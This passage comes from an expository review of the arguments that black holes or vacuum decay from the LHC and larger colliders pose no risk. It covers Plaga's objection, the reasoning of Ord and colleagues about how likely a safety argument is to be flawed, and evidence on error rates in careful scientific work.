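*Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) begins with Stephen Hawking's discovery that black holes lose energy as radiation. Small holes radiate fastest, and one made at the LHC should last about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. Nobody has detected this radiation directly, and Hawking's derivation used waves of such high frequency that known physics may not apply to them. Later derivations avoid this problem. William Unruh called the original derivation "nonsense" but thought the effect "almost certainly right".

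A more general argument that such black holes would decay does not rely on Hawking's calculation. In quantum mechanics, a heavy object decays into lighter ones unless some conserved quantity, such as electric charge, prevents it. Ordinary particles could carry away all the conserved quantities of a black hole made from two quarks, so it should be able to decay into particles like those that made it. Both arguments assume that quantum mechanics still holds for objects ruled by gravity, for which physicists have no complete theory.

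### Stable black holes should keep their charge

If black holes do not decay, most of those made from quarks would be electrically charged, because quarks are charged. Physicists have long measured how matter slows charged particles, and the slowing does not depend on what the particle is made of. Giddings and Mangano calculate that the Earth would stop charged holes of up to about 7 TeV, and the Sun those of well over 100 TeV. Cosmic rays would therefore have left billions of such holes inside both bodies, with no visible effect.

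This argument fails if the holes lose their charge, because neutral holes could pass through the Earth and the Sun without stopping. In the Schwinger effect, a strong enough electric field creates pairs of charged particles, which would neutralise the hole. But this effect depends on quantum principles much like those behind Hawking radiation, so if those principles failed and holes did not evaporate, the holes should not lose their charge either.

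An error that ruled out both Hawking radiation and the Schwinger effect would therefore do no harm. A dangerous error would have to stop black holes from evaporating but still let them lose their charge. Giddings and Mangano know of no consistent theory in which that happens, but they admit that present knowledge does not strictly exclude it, because the Schwinger effect takes place outside the black hole's horizon, whereas Hawking radiation involves the horizon itself. The survivor effect also weakens the charge argument, which relies on the survival of the Earth and the Sun.

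### Old stars rule out fast growth

Giddings and Mangano then assume that the holes are both stable and neutral. Cosmic rays strike the Earth from outside, so any holes they made would leave at nearly the speed of light and pass through. Most holes from the LHC would also escape into space, but a few might be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold. The danger depends on how fast such a hole would grow:

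growth in mass per second = π × (capture radius)² × density of the surroundings × speed

The capture radius is the distance within which the black hole's gravity overcomes the forces holding matter in place. At first, the main such force is the electric force that keeps a nucleus in its atom. Once the capture radius is wider than an atom, the hole draws in whole atoms, and its growth depends on how quickly the surrounding material can flow towards it.

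Beyond a certain distance, gravity returns to its ordinary, weak form. If this crossover distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole would do most of its growing under weak gravity, and would take longer than the Sun's remaining lifetime to consume the Earth. More extra dimensions generally mean a shorter crossover distance, so theories with the fewest extra dimensions are the most dangerous.

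| Dimensions of space and time | Shortest time to consume the Earth | Longest time to consume a dense star |
|---|---|---|
| 5, strongly curved | about 300,000 years | a few thousand years (white dwarf) |
| 6 | tens of thousands of years | a few thousand years (white dwarf) |
| 7 | 6 to 80 billion years | 80 million years (white dwarf) |
| 8 or more | about 100 billion years | 10 million years (neutron star) |

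For the dangerous theories, the evidence of safety comes from white dwarfs, burnt-out stars with about the mass of the Sun and the size of the Earth. They are dense enough to stop even neutral black holes moving at nearly the speed of light. Giddings and Mangano estimate that cosmic rays would leave more than 5,000 black holes in a suitable white dwarf within ten million years, even if all the rays were iron nuclei, which would make the fewest. They list eight white dwarfs that are massive enough and have weak enough magnetic fields, aged from about 100 million to 2.5 billion years. If fast-growing black holes existed, they should already have destroyed these stars.

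Neutron stars are even denser, but their magnetic fields reduce the energy of incoming cosmic rays. Black holes could still reach a neutron star from a companion star hit by cosmic rays, or form when neutrinos hit the neutron star itself. Nobody had yet measured these neutrinos, so Giddings and Mangano treat the neutrino argument as good but not certain.

The star argument assumes that Hawking was wrong, so it does not use the quantum theory of black holes. It depends on general relativity extended to more dimensions, the ordinary physics of matter, and astronomers' estimates of stellar ages and cosmic rays. Like the charge argument, it also assumes that cosmic rays would make any black hole that the LHC could.

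Giddings and Mangano also make the comparison more robust by using the same theory of black hole growth for the Earth and the stars. If black holes grew more slowly than they calculated, the stars would be weaker evidence, but the Earth would also be safer. They assumed the fastest plausible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the stars, so a moderate error in either direction should not matter. The comparison fails only if a black hole could harm the Earth without destroying a star, or could stop in the Earth but pass through a white dwarf.

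### CERN's report

Ellis and colleagues began by comparing LHC collisions with cosmic rays. About 10¹⁷ proton collisions were expected in each of the LHC's two main detectors over its lifetime. More than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least as much energy have struck the Earth since it formed, equal to about a hundred thousand complete LHC programmes. The Sun has received the equivalent of about a billion. They conceded that these comparisons are inexact because cosmic rays produce fast-moving particles, and relied on Giddings and Mangano to resolve this problem for black holes.

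The group had new evidence on strangelets from the Brookhaven collider. Kent had questioned the lunar argument's reliance on iron collisions and its assumed range of strangelet speeds. Brookhaven had since collided copper nuclei, which are close to iron in size, and the same model described the particles produced in copper and gold collisions. The speeds of ordinary particles either matched the assumed range or spread more widely. These results support the lunar argument, although nobody has measured the speed of a strangelet.

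The Brookhaven data also showed that heavy-ion collisions behave like a furnace at more than a trillion degrees. A strangelet should fall apart at a small fraction of that temperature, so the group compared making one to making an ice cube in a furnace. Strangelets would be even less likely at the LHC, where collisions would be at least as hot and protons and neutrons would be spread more thinly. The group said a thousand heavy-ion collisions at the LHC would be enough for a first test of this model.

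The discussion of vacuum decay was weaker. Ellis and colleagues argued that if particle collisions could trigger it, cosmic rays would already have done so, yet the universe still exists. They did not address the survivor effect there, although Tegmark and Bostrom had published their criticism in 2005.

The report concluded that there was no basis for any concern about new particles or forms of matter from the LHC.

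### Plaga's objection

In *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes* (2008), Rainer Plaga proposed a black hole that could damage the Earth but leave white dwarfs unharmed. Plaga used a published model by Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms in which small black holes radiate far less than Hawking predicted, and radiate more as they grow.

In his example, a hole trapped in the Earth reaches a mass of about one kilogram in two thousandths of a second. It then gives off 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, about 1,300 times the heat that flows from the Earth's interior. The radiation pushes back the matter falling in, so the hole stops growing and turns about 17,000 tonnes of rock into radiation every year. Near the surface, it would release the energy of a 12-megaton bomb every second. But in a white dwarf its output would be about one ten-thousandth of the heat the star naturally loses,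 so the survival of old white dwarfs would not rule out such a hole.

Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes*, replied that Plaga's figure for the radiated power was too high by a factor of 10²³, even though his scenario assumed weakened radiation. Under Hawking's theory, a hole's radiation depends on its radius, and a hole as wide as Plaga's, about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre, would emit about a tenth of a microwatt. Giddings and Mangano traced the error to a formula that links mass and radius in ordinary four-dimensional gravity, which would make a one-kilogram hole about 10²⁰ times narrower than Plaga's.

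In a later version of his paper, Plaga answered that he had used Casadio and Harms's formula, and had used the ordinary four-dimensional one only to set the radiated power at a single, much larger mass. This answers only part of the criticism, because in his own scenario a hole of that mass is far wider than the four-dimensional formula implies. If the radiation is as weak as Giddings and Mangano calculate, it could not stop the hole growing, and the evidence from white dwarfs would apply again.

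Casadio and his colleagues also argued in 2009 that black holes would not grow catastrophically. Plaga objected that they had assumed, without giving a reason, that an important mass in their model was below 10,000 kilograms. By his calculation, growth becomes catastrophic if the extra dimension curves over more than about 15 micrometres, and experiments had excluded only values above 44 micrometres.

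Plaga's other objection was simpler, and Giddings and Mangano did not address it in their short reply. Their calculation of how white dwarfs stop black holes assumes that every hole has at least three times the mass at which gravity becomes strong. Physicists have no reliable theory of how lighter holes behave. If these interacted with matter more weakly than expected, they might pass through white dwarfs.

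The margin is modest in some cases. With six dimensions, a white dwarf of the Sun's mass contains only about twice the material needed to stop the heaviest black hole the LHC could make, while one of 1.2 solar masses contains about six times as much as needed. Plaga found a real gap in the argument from stars, but the arguments from decay and charge would also have to fail for a black hole to be dangerous.

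He also proposed that CERN raise the energy in steps of about a factor of two and look for danger signs before each increase. CERN had planned to begin at more than five times the energy of any earlier collider. The detectors would permanently record only about one collision in ten million, so he suggested programming them to recognise a possible black hole and stop the machine.

### The best case for no significant risk

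Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever" from black holes at the LHC. For a black hole to destroy the Earth within the Sun's lifetime, extra dimensions must exist and make gravity strong at energies the LHC can reach. Both Hawking's prediction and the broader quantum argument that black holes decay must be wrong, yet the holes must nevertheless lose their charge. The crossover distance must also be above 20 nanometres, and such holes must somehow not have destroyed the white dwarfs and neutron stars.

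Most physicists think the first condition is unlikely and that it is close to impossible for black holes not to decay. An error in one calculation would not be enough to cause a disaster, because the arguments depend on different parts of physics. The star argument may also cover other unknown objects, if they interact with matter about as strongly and grow in a similar way.

This argument is much stronger than the one for Brookhaven, where reviewers multiplied uncertain numbers to reach a bound on the risk. Its main limit is that it covers only one kind of disaster, in which an object sits inside the Earth and consumes it.

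### A limit of 1,000 deaths

Ord and colleagues asked how reliable the safety argument would have to be for the LHC to be an acceptable risk. Destroying the Earth would kill at least the 6.5 billion people then alive. Suppose that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the collider. The total risk must then be below 1,000 ÷ 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Since the total is never smaller than the flaw term, the flaw term has to be below this limit too:

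P(X|¬A) P(¬A) ≤ 1.5 × 10⁻⁷

"Probing the Improbable" suggests that one in a thousand is a reasonable probability of a flaw for many arguments, but uses one in ten thousand for the LHC's. At that figure, the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed must be below 0.15 per cent for the overall risk to be acceptable. The table shows how this limit changes with the probability of a flaw and the acceptable overall risk.

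| Acceptable expected deaths | Flaw probability | Highest acceptable risk if flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 6,500 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 650 (0.15%) |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | about 15% |
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 650,000 |

Ord and his co-authors thought it too bold to assume a figure below 0.15 per cent without a substantive argument, and without one they could find no plausible set of the three numbers that met the limit. The safety report should therefore not be the final assessment. Before relying on it alone, they wanted estimates of the probability that its argument was flawed and of the risk if it was, and decisions on how many expected deaths to accept and how to value future generations. This work would require people from outside theoretical physics.

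Ord and colleagues also praised the thoroughness of Giddings and Mangano's report, which did not give a probability of disaster. The charge argument matters only if the theory of decay fails, and the star argument matters only if the theory and the charge argument both fail. Ord and colleagues judged the combined arguments significantly stronger than any one of them alone, and accepted that independent checks could strengthen the case further.

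Giddings and Mangano's list of conditions supplies part of the missing argument. Even if their paper contained an error, the LHC could make black holes only if the right kind of extra dimensions existed. Suppose a reader gives that a one-in-a-hundred chance, though many physicists would put it far lower. The risk of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed then stays below 0.15 per cent as long as the remaining conditions have a combined chance below 15 per cent. But this reasoning covers only black holes that consume matter, and the safety argument could also be flawed because it leaves out a danger that nobody has imagined.

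### Black holes and the Higgs vacuum

The idea that a black hole might trigger vacuum decay dates from the 1980s, and calculations published in 2015 applied it to small black holes and the Higgs field. This field, which gives many particles their mass, may not be in its lowest-energy state. If so, a large energy barrier separates it from a lower state, and crossing that barrier by chance should take far longer than the age of the universe.

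Burda, Gregory and Moss (2015), in *Gravity and the stability of the Higgs vacuum*, calculated that a small black hole could make vacuum decay much easier, with a bubble of the new vacuum forming around it. Decay would then take millions of Planck times (each about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds) instead of billions of years. They noted that suitable holes might be left over from the early universe, or might form at the LHC if large extra dimensions exist. In a longer paper that year, *Vacuum metastability with black holes*, they found conditions under which a hole would trigger the decay before it could evaporate.

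These first calculations used a simplified, thin-walled bubble. *The fate of the Higgs vacuum* (Burda, Gregory and Moss, 2016) reached the same conclusion for bubbles of any shape. *Higgs Cosmology and Dark Matter* (2018) puts the dangerous range at 10⁵ to 10⁹ Planck masses, or about two grams to 20 kilograms.

Evaporation, the first argument in the 2008 safety case, does not rule out this danger, because a hole could do the damage before it evaporated. The white dwarf argument does not rule it out either, because this danger does not involve swallowing matter. However, the range of two grams to 20 kilograms comes from calculations about leftover holes. A hole from the LHC would have at most about ten times the mass at which gravity becomes strong in theories with extra dimensions, so the range does not show that the LHC could trigger the decay.

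Both of the 2015 papers discuss collider black holes. The strongest general reason to think they are safe is again that cosmic rays would make the same holes. The speed of the holes complicated the arguments about strangelets and growing black holes, but it doesn't matter here, because a bubble would spread at nearly the speed of light wherever it formed, so a hole would not have to stop inside anything. Gregory and Moss (2016), in *The Fate of the Higgs Vacuum*, conclude that either the universe contains no tiny black holes or some unknown physics stabilises the vacuum. If cosmic rays do make such holes, the vacuum must be stabilised, and the LHC's holes would be harmless too.

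But this is also an argument from survival, so it needs something like Tegmark and Bostrom's limit on how often natural vacuum decay happens, which has the weaknesses Kent found. The mechanism is speculative, and nothing in these papers shows that the LHC is dangerous. Ellis and colleagues wrote in 2008 that they had considered "all the proposed speculative scenarios", but their discussion of vacuum decay did not mention black holes as a possible trigger.

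### Years of running, and larger colliders

The LHC first collided protons in 2009 and has since run for years at 13 TeV or slightly more. This record rules out some disasters. If Plaga's hole had formed near the surface, the explosion would have destroyed the area around CERN, and survivors elsewhere would have seen it. The detectors have found no microscopic black holes, which makes the theories that predict them at these energies less likely. But the main searches are designed to detect the spray of particles from a decaying hole, and a stable, neutral hole would leave no such spray.

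The collider's operating record is weak evidence against the disaster that worried critics most, a black hole that destroys the Earth. On Giddings and Mangano's figures, even the fastest-growing black holes would need tens of thousands of years to consume the planet, so we would expect no visible harm after less than two decades whether or not the collider had produced one. Vacuum decay would have killed everyone immediately, so the lack of any report of it is also weak evidence of safety.

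Larger colliders will need their own assessments. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, studied a proposed 100 TeV collider, assuming that black holes never decay. They calculated how many black holes the Earth would trap and what similar ones would do to white dwarfs and neutron stars, and they ruled out the production of stable, electrically charged black holes. They also considered natural processes, omitted from earlier studies, that might produce black holes.

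Cosmic rays provide less evidence about a 100 TeV collider than about the LHC. A cosmic-ray proton needs about 5 × 10¹⁸ electronvolts to match a 100 TeV collision, roughly 50 times as much as for an LHC collision. On the approximate energy distribution that Giddings and Mangano used, such protons arrive about 2,600 times less often than those that match the LHC. An iron nucleus would need about 3 × 10²⁰ electronvolts, because its energy is divided among 56 protons and neutrons, and the most energetic cosmic rays in CERN's 2008 report reach only about 10²⁰. If nearly all the highest-energy cosmic rays were iron, their collisions with stars would provide little evidence about what a 100 TeV collider might produce.

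## How often do careful scientific analyses contain serious errors?

A carefully checked scientific argument probably has a 0.1% to 1% chance of containing a serious error. Nobody has measured the rate for safety arguments about global catastrophes, because scientists have written only a handful of them. The estimate has to come from other careful work that was later found to be right or wrong.

### Retractions, doses and spreadsheets

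Ord and colleagues first looked at retracted papers. In 2007 Cokol and co-workers found 6.3 retractions for every 100,000 papers in MEDLINE, a database of biomedical papers from over 5,000 journals. Using a statistical model, they estimated that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Compared with that range, Ord and colleagues thought their own figure of one in a thousand was rather optimistic.

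Journals retract some papers for misconduct, but unintentional errors accounted for 62 per cent of retractions between 1982 and 2002. Ord and colleagues treat the retraction rate as a lower bound on serious flaws, because some errors go unnoticed and others do not call for retraction. The 2007 count is old and comes from biomedicine. A newer count would not settle how common serious errors are, because retractions become more common when editors look harder as well as when authors make more mistakes.

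Hospital drug errors show how often people make mistakes in simple tasks when lives are at stake. Studies of drug charts found errors in 1.2 to 31 per cent of doses given, with a median of about 5 per cent. Between 15 and 40 per cent of those errors involved the size of the dose, so staff gave the wrong amount about 1 to 2 per cent of the time. Ord and his co-authors assumed that risk analysts are better at arithmetic than hospital staff and have more time to check, but that their error rate is not many orders of magnitude lower. They settled on one mistake in a thousand simple calculations. This adjustment is a guess, and some wrong doses presumably come from misread handwriting rather than bad arithmetic.

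In a random sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of the statistical results were flawed, mostly because of rounding and copying mistakes. Auditors find mistakes in around 88 per cent of spreadsheets in everyday use. These rates are high because they include the many mistakes that make no difference.

Software errors can also stay hidden until somebody uses a program under unusual conditions. A bug in a standard search routine in the Java programming language went unnoticed for nine years because it affected only searches of very large lists. A safety calculation may well run its software in ranges that nobody has tested.

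### How often physicists miss

Measurements in physics are closer to the collider reviewers' work, and later research can check them. A physicist reports a value with a standard error, an estimate of how far off the value is likely to be. If errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), about 5 per cent of results will be off by more than two standard errors, and fewer than one in a million by more than five.

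Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, compared historical measurements of constants with later, better ones and found that physicists had consistently underestimated their errors. They defined a "surprise index", the share of new results that fall more than 2.3 reported standard errors from the old value, which should be about 2 per cent. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, summarise the results as about 10 to 40 per cent. A more detailed summary on the blog Overcoming Bias gives 7 per cent, more than three times the expected share, for the largest set, 306 estimates of particle properties. Seven smaller sets ranged from 7 to 57 per cent, with a median of 14.

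Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, paired the earliest measurement of each quantity with the most recent one. He kept a pair only if the new measurement was at least four times as precise as the old, so that he could treat it as the true value. That left 79 pairs for the masses and lifetimes of particles, 185 for the magnetism of nuclei and 76 for how nuclei scatter neutrons. A typical error was the 1961 value for the electron's mass, which turned out to be 3.3 standard errors too low.

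Between 15 and 30 per cent of the old values were off by more than two standard errors, and about 5 per cent were off by more than four, roughly 700 times the share expected under a normal distribution. Shlyakhter excluded values that were off by ten standard errors or more, to keep out major mistakes, so his figures understate the problem.

He explained the pattern by supposing that the true error is larger than the reported one by a factor that varies at random. The resulting curve falls off much more slowly than the bell curve. For physical measurements, the chance of missing by more than x reported standard errors is roughly:

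e^(−x/1.3)

On the bell curve, a result with a margin of six standard errors fails about two times in a billion, while on Shlyakhter's curve it fails about once in a hundred. Shlyakhter's curve is based on only 340 pairs, so it is least certain at the large margins that matter most for safety, but the two rates differ by a factor of millions.

In the largest study of this kind, *Not Normal*, the physicist David Bailey (2016) collected about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, each measured at least five times. For every pair of measurements of the same quantity, he divided the difference by their combined standard error. The table shows how often pairs differed by more than two, five and ten combined standard errors.

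| Measurements | Number | More than 2 | More than 5 | More than 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons between laboratories | 14,097 | 35% | 12% | 4.2% |
| Nuclear physics | 12,380 | 16% | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| Particle physics | 8,469 | 16% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Particle physics, stable particles only | 3,041 | 9.1% | 0.7% | 0.05% |
| Medicine | 5,580 | 18% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Seven fundamental constants | 320 | 22% | 7.8% | 2.9% |
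| Expected from the bell curve | – | 4.6% | 0.00006% | practically never |

In the laboratory comparisons, many laboratories measured the same sample without knowing the right answer or each other's results. They ranged from national standards institutes to commercial testing firms, and this mix may explain part of their poor results.

Published measurements might disagree more than measurements in general because journals prefer surprising results, as a reader of *Overcoming Bias* suggested about the 1986 figures. Bailey argues that such selection cannot produce misses this large if the errors follow the bell curve, because journals would have to reject millions of studies for every false result at five standard errors. He also found that dropping results from before 2000 left the excess of large misses in most fields, and that measurements of quantities of greater interest agreed no better.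 Newton's gravitational constant is the worst of the constants. Bailey (2018) reports that 17 per cent of the differences between its measurements exceed five standard errors, and that one measurement disagrees by 65.

Six national laboratories had the best record, when they compared their standards of length, mass and similar quantities. Bailey estimates that about 0.1 per cent of such results would miss by more than five standard errors, although his table gives nearer 0.05 per cent for a curve of that shape. Even the lower figure is about a thousand times the rate for a bell curve. The same laboratories did far worse when they measured contaminants in samples such as salmon and sediment, where his fitted curve implies that several per cent would miss by that much. An institution's good record at one task is therefore weak evidence of its reliability at another.

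Physicists have found the causes of some of the large misses, and these causes fall into the same classes as the errors in safety arguments. The recommended value of the fine-structure constant, which measures the strength of electromagnetism, moved by 6.5 standard errors between 2006 and 2010 because of a mistake in a theoretical calculation. A German team's 1996 value for Newton's constant was off by 50 standard errors because of a plausible but wrong assumption about part of the apparatus, and the mistake took eight years to find. Physicists worked at CERN's previous large collider for five years before they discovered that electric current from passing trains was leaking through the machine and disturbing its magnets. Their error bars had not included this effect because nobody had thought of it.

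### Adding up the steps

Safety arguments usually contain many steps, and a small chance of error in each adds up. If every step has the same chance ε of being wrong, and errors in different steps are independent, the chance of at least one error in n steps is:

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

Ord and colleagues count around 30 steps in the supernova argument that Dar and his colleagues made for the Brookhaven collider's safety. If each step has a one in ten thousand chance of being wrong, the formula gives about a 0.3 per cent chance of a mistake somewhere in the argument. That is about 150,000 times Dar's upper bound on the risk, which was 2 in 100 million over ten years.

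| Chance of error per step | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 26% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 3.0% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% |

One in ten thousand is a lenient choice. Ord and his co-authors' figure for a simple calculation, one in a thousand, would put the total at 3 per cent. Errors may cluster, for instance because one person did several of the steps, and then the chance of at least one error is lower. But it cannot fall below the chance of an error in the least reliable step, and Ord and his co-authors point out that a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error in a single step far exceeds Dar's bound.

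The formula includes mistakes of any size, and some are harmless, like the overestimate of nitrogen fusion in the 1946 report on igniting the atmosphere. If only one mistake in ten were serious enough to void the argument, the 0.3 per cent figure would fall to 0.03 per cent. Nobody knows the right fraction, which depends mostly on how many steps use deliberately pessimistic values and how large the final margin is.

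### Things that could not happen

A safety argument can also fail by extending a correct finding to conditions where it doesn't hold. In May 1940, after newspapers and the public had become alarmed that uranium experiments might blow up New York, *Scientific American* published Jean Harrington's article "Don't Worry—It Can't Happen". Harrington reported a French experiment in which a chain reaction started in a mass of uranium under water and then died out. The French physicists cautioned that this result might hold only for their own set-up, but Harrington added that most scientists thought it very likely held in general.

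Five years later there were atomic bombs. Anders Sandberg, one of Ord's co-authors, discusses the article in a blog post, *Don't Worry*, because the reassurance reminded him of claims that artificial intelligence will stay safe. The neutrons released in the French experiment moved too fast to split enough other nuclei. But engineers could build a reactor by surrounding the uranium with a material that slows neutrons, or a bomb by using a substance such as plutonium that fast neutrons split readily. Sandberg concludes that evidence from known conditions supports a claim of safety only if nobody can change the conditions, or if the result extends smoothly to new ones. The evidence must also rule out the specific thing that would cause the harm.

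Harrington's article was magazine journalism about a young science, and it is famous only because it was so wrong. Like Castle Bravo, it can't be used to estimate how often such claims fail, but it does show a kind of mistake that error bars miss. The 1946 report partly guarded against this mistake by considering every temperature. The cosmic-ray arguments for colliders were more vulnerable to it, because natural collisions do not exactly match those in a collider.

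The space shuttle is a rarer example because experience could test its very small reported probability of failure. According to Perlmutter (2024), an investigation after the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 found that NASA had officially predicted one failure in 100,000 launches, despite having strong evidence against that figure. Two of the shuttles' 135 missions ended in the loss of the craft and crew. If the official figure had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million, so almost all the risk lay in the possibility that the estimate was wrong.

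### The answer people wanted

Errors are more likely to survive when they support the answer the investigators hoped for or expected. Ord and colleagues call this expectation bias. They think it is likely to affect risk assessments, since advocates of an experiment may be inclined to find it safe and protesters to find it dangerous.

Bailey found that two measurements of the same physical quantity agree better if they were published close together in time. Either the physicists used the same methods and so made the same mistakes, or they looked for errors only until their result matched the accepted one. Between 1935 and 1941, for example, measurements of the speed of light agreed on a value 17 kilometres per second too low. Biologists likewise counted 48 human chromosomes instead of 46 for more than 30 years.

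Scientists check unwelcome or surprising results much more closely. Bailey notes that claims of neutrinos travelling faster than light and of direct evidence for the universe's first rapid expansion did not survive to formal publication, although both had a strength of six standard errors. That scrutiny worked, but a finding that an experiment is safe gives nobody a similar reason to check.

The Brookhaven dispute fits this pattern, though it offers very few cases. The reviewers' misstatements made the collider look safer, and the slips by their critic, Kent, made it look more dangerous.

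Because of expectation bias, published measurements also agree more closely than their accuracy justifies. They can all agree and still be wrong, so Bailey treats his rates of disagreement as lower bounds.

### Weighing the evidence

None of these error rates applies directly to a safety argument. A retracted biology paper may have been checked by two reviewers for a few hours, while dozens of physicists had strong reasons to look for flaws in the collider reports. A dose calculation has to produce the right number, but a safety argument only has to be right about which side of a threshold a quantity falls on, and the quantity is often far from the threshold.

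How much a wide margin helps depends on the kind of error. In Bailey's data, doubling the margin from five to ten standard errors cuts the failure rate only about four- to sevenfold in nuclear physics, particle physics and medicine. If errors followed a bell curve, it would cut the rate by a factor of more than 10¹⁶. A margin of a few standard errors is therefore weak protection. The Trinity bomb, however, fell short of heating enough air by a factor of about a hundred million, and a faulty instrument or an arithmetic slip could hardly have caused an error that large. Only an overlooked process could have, and we can learn little from the rates for retractions, doses and measurements about how often physicists overlook one.

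Some experts do judge probabilities well. Hammitt and Shlyakhter cite studies showing that weather forecasters' probabilities of rain match how often it rains, and that physicians judge their patients' chances of survival fairly accurately. Forecasters deal with many similar events and quickly learn whether they were right, but people who assess the risk of destroying the Earth get no such feedback.

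More information does not necessarily correct overconfidence. Shlyakhter examined American forecasts of 1990 energy use. Those made in 1987 were somewhat more accurate than those made in 1983, but the forecasters had narrowed their uncertainty ranges, so the true value fell outside them about as often as before.

The record of safety reviews is short. Critics found that the two 1999 Brookhaven reviews each contained an argument that did not hold as written, and the Castle Bravo fallout forecast failed outright. The lack of any global disaster so far is weak evidence that such reviews are reliable, because of the survivor effect.

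For a single line of argument that qualified people have written and others have checked, a defensible estimate of the chance of a serious error is between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. The lower end matches the best measurements in Bailey's study and the bottom of the modelled retraction rates. The upper end matches the top of those retraction rates, and is also roughly the chance of a serious mistake in a 30-step argument if one step in 3,000 contains one. A long, new argument that no outsider has tried to break could easily be several times more likely to contain a serious error. One in ten thousand, the figure that Ord and colleagues assumed for the Large Hadron Collider for the sake of argument, is reasonable only for a case with several lines of reasoning that rest on different physics. None of the data sets supports a lower figure, since even the most careful laboratories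 get badly wrong results more often than that.

The right value within the range depends mainly on the number of steps, the width of the margin and how hard sceptics have tried to find a fault. It also depends on what counts as a flaw. If every error that breaks a step counts, the flaw probability is high, but the risk if flawed must be low, because most such errors leave the danger as remote as before. A stricter definition, which counts only errors that leave the conclusion without any support, gives a lower flaw probability and a higher risk if flawed. Both definitions can give the same flaw term, but combining the high flaw probability from the loose one with the high risk from the strict one would exaggerate it.

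## How likely is disaster if the safety argument is wrong?

Nobody has a well-supported figure for the probability of disaster if the safety argument is wrong. Error rates in careful science suggest how often an argument contains a serious mistake, but not how likely a catastrophe is when it does. Ord and colleagues call this probability the hardest part of their formula to estimate, and they think few people would dispute that "we really have very little idea" what value to give it.

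The lower limit on the risk is proportional to the chance of disaster if the safety argument is wrong. Suppose experts put the chance of destroying the Earth at one in a billion, and their argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. If a flawed argument would mean a one-in-ten chance of disaster, the possibility of a flaw adds a risk of one in 10,000. The total risk is then about 100,000 times the experts' figure, or about 650,000 expected deaths in a population of 6.5 billion. If a flawed argument would instead mean a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the possibility of a flaw adds only one in a billion. The total is then about two in a billion, or 13 expected deaths.

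To choose between such values, a reader has to suppose the argument has failed and ask what other reasons remain for expecting safety. The answer depends on which part failed. An arithmetic slip in one paper leaves the underlying physics as well supported as before, but a mistake in the physics may also undermine other reasons that seemed separate.

### Who has to argue for a number

Ord and his co-authors hold that a very low value for this probability needs its own argument, because a failed safety argument no longer gives any reason to think the danger is tiny. They therefore would not assume, without further argument, that the LHC met their limit of 0.15 per cent. They accept that people can know some small probabilities, citing Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody could run a lottery if nobody could correctly predict probabilities below one in a million. But a lottery's organisers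 know how many combinations there are, whereas nobody has a similar list of the ways in which a safety argument might be wrong.

Many physicists think the risk is negligible even if a particular paper contains a mistake, because the principles that rule out the disaster do not depend on that paper. Hans Bethe took this view when he called ignition of the atmosphere simply impossible. Busza and colleagues defended it in more detail for the Brookhaven collider, RHIC. They wrote that a disaster there would require several independent and robust theoretical arguments to be wrong at once. They thought it reasonable to assume that the laws of physics would not break down in bizarre ways under conditions only slightly different from those already explored. Other accelerators had collided elementary particles at higher energies than RHIC would, but RHIC would collide more quarks at once and heat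 a larger volume. They also warned that no limit on the risk is possible if a critic may assume arbitrarily poor physics.

The Brookhaven team replied that the loopholes critics had found in the cosmic-ray evidence, even if real, would only remove one reason for thinking a dangerous strangelet unlikely. They would not make one more likely, and the theoretical reasons against it would remain.

This reply is strong against errors in the evidence but weaker against errors in the theory. The team trusted its theoretical arguments where they left a margin of many orders of magnitude. For black holes, it estimated that gravity in a RHIC collision would be about 10²² times too weak to match the nuclear force. Within a few years, however, theorists had published extra-dimension models in which the LHC could make black holes. No experiment has confirmed these models, but the margin had depended on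 an assumption about space that serious theorists were willing to drop.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* (2023) argues that Bethe confused objective and subjective probability, and that even if ignition was physically impossible, he should still have been uncertain about the calculations. The newsletter quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who recalled that shortly before the first test a man asked him to check a calculation of the probability that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. (Bethe later denied that there had ever been such a probability.) The arithmetic looked correct to Hamming, but he doubted the formulas for how readily oxygen and nitrogen nuclei would react, because no experiment could reach the energies involved. The man replied that he wanted the arithmetic checked, not the physics.

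Hamming's story is evidence about how likely the safety argument was to be flawed. It provides little evidence about how likely disaster was if the argument was flawed, because on the figures in the 1946 report, the bomb fell so far short of heating enough air that an error in those formulas would have been harmless. The newsletter concludes that Trinity could have ended in catastrophe, but the doubts it describes do not show how likely that was.

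Dismissals by physicists are also hard to turn into numbers. Frank Close, a physicist at Oxford, called the idea that the LHC could end the world "ridiculous". In *Three arguments against turning the Large Hadron Collider on*, a post on an Oxford ethics blog, a critic asked whether he meant impossible or only very unlikely. Kent explains that the difference matters because scientists in everyday research often drop a hypothesis that has at best a 1 per cent chance of being right, and seldom take seriously a scenario that needs two or three such hypotheses. Multiplying two or three 1 per cent chances gives one in 10,000 or one in a million. A physicist can sensibly ignore such odds when choosing what to work on, but Kent calls even a one-in-a-million chance of error alarmingly high when the Earth is at stake.

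### Thorstad's objection

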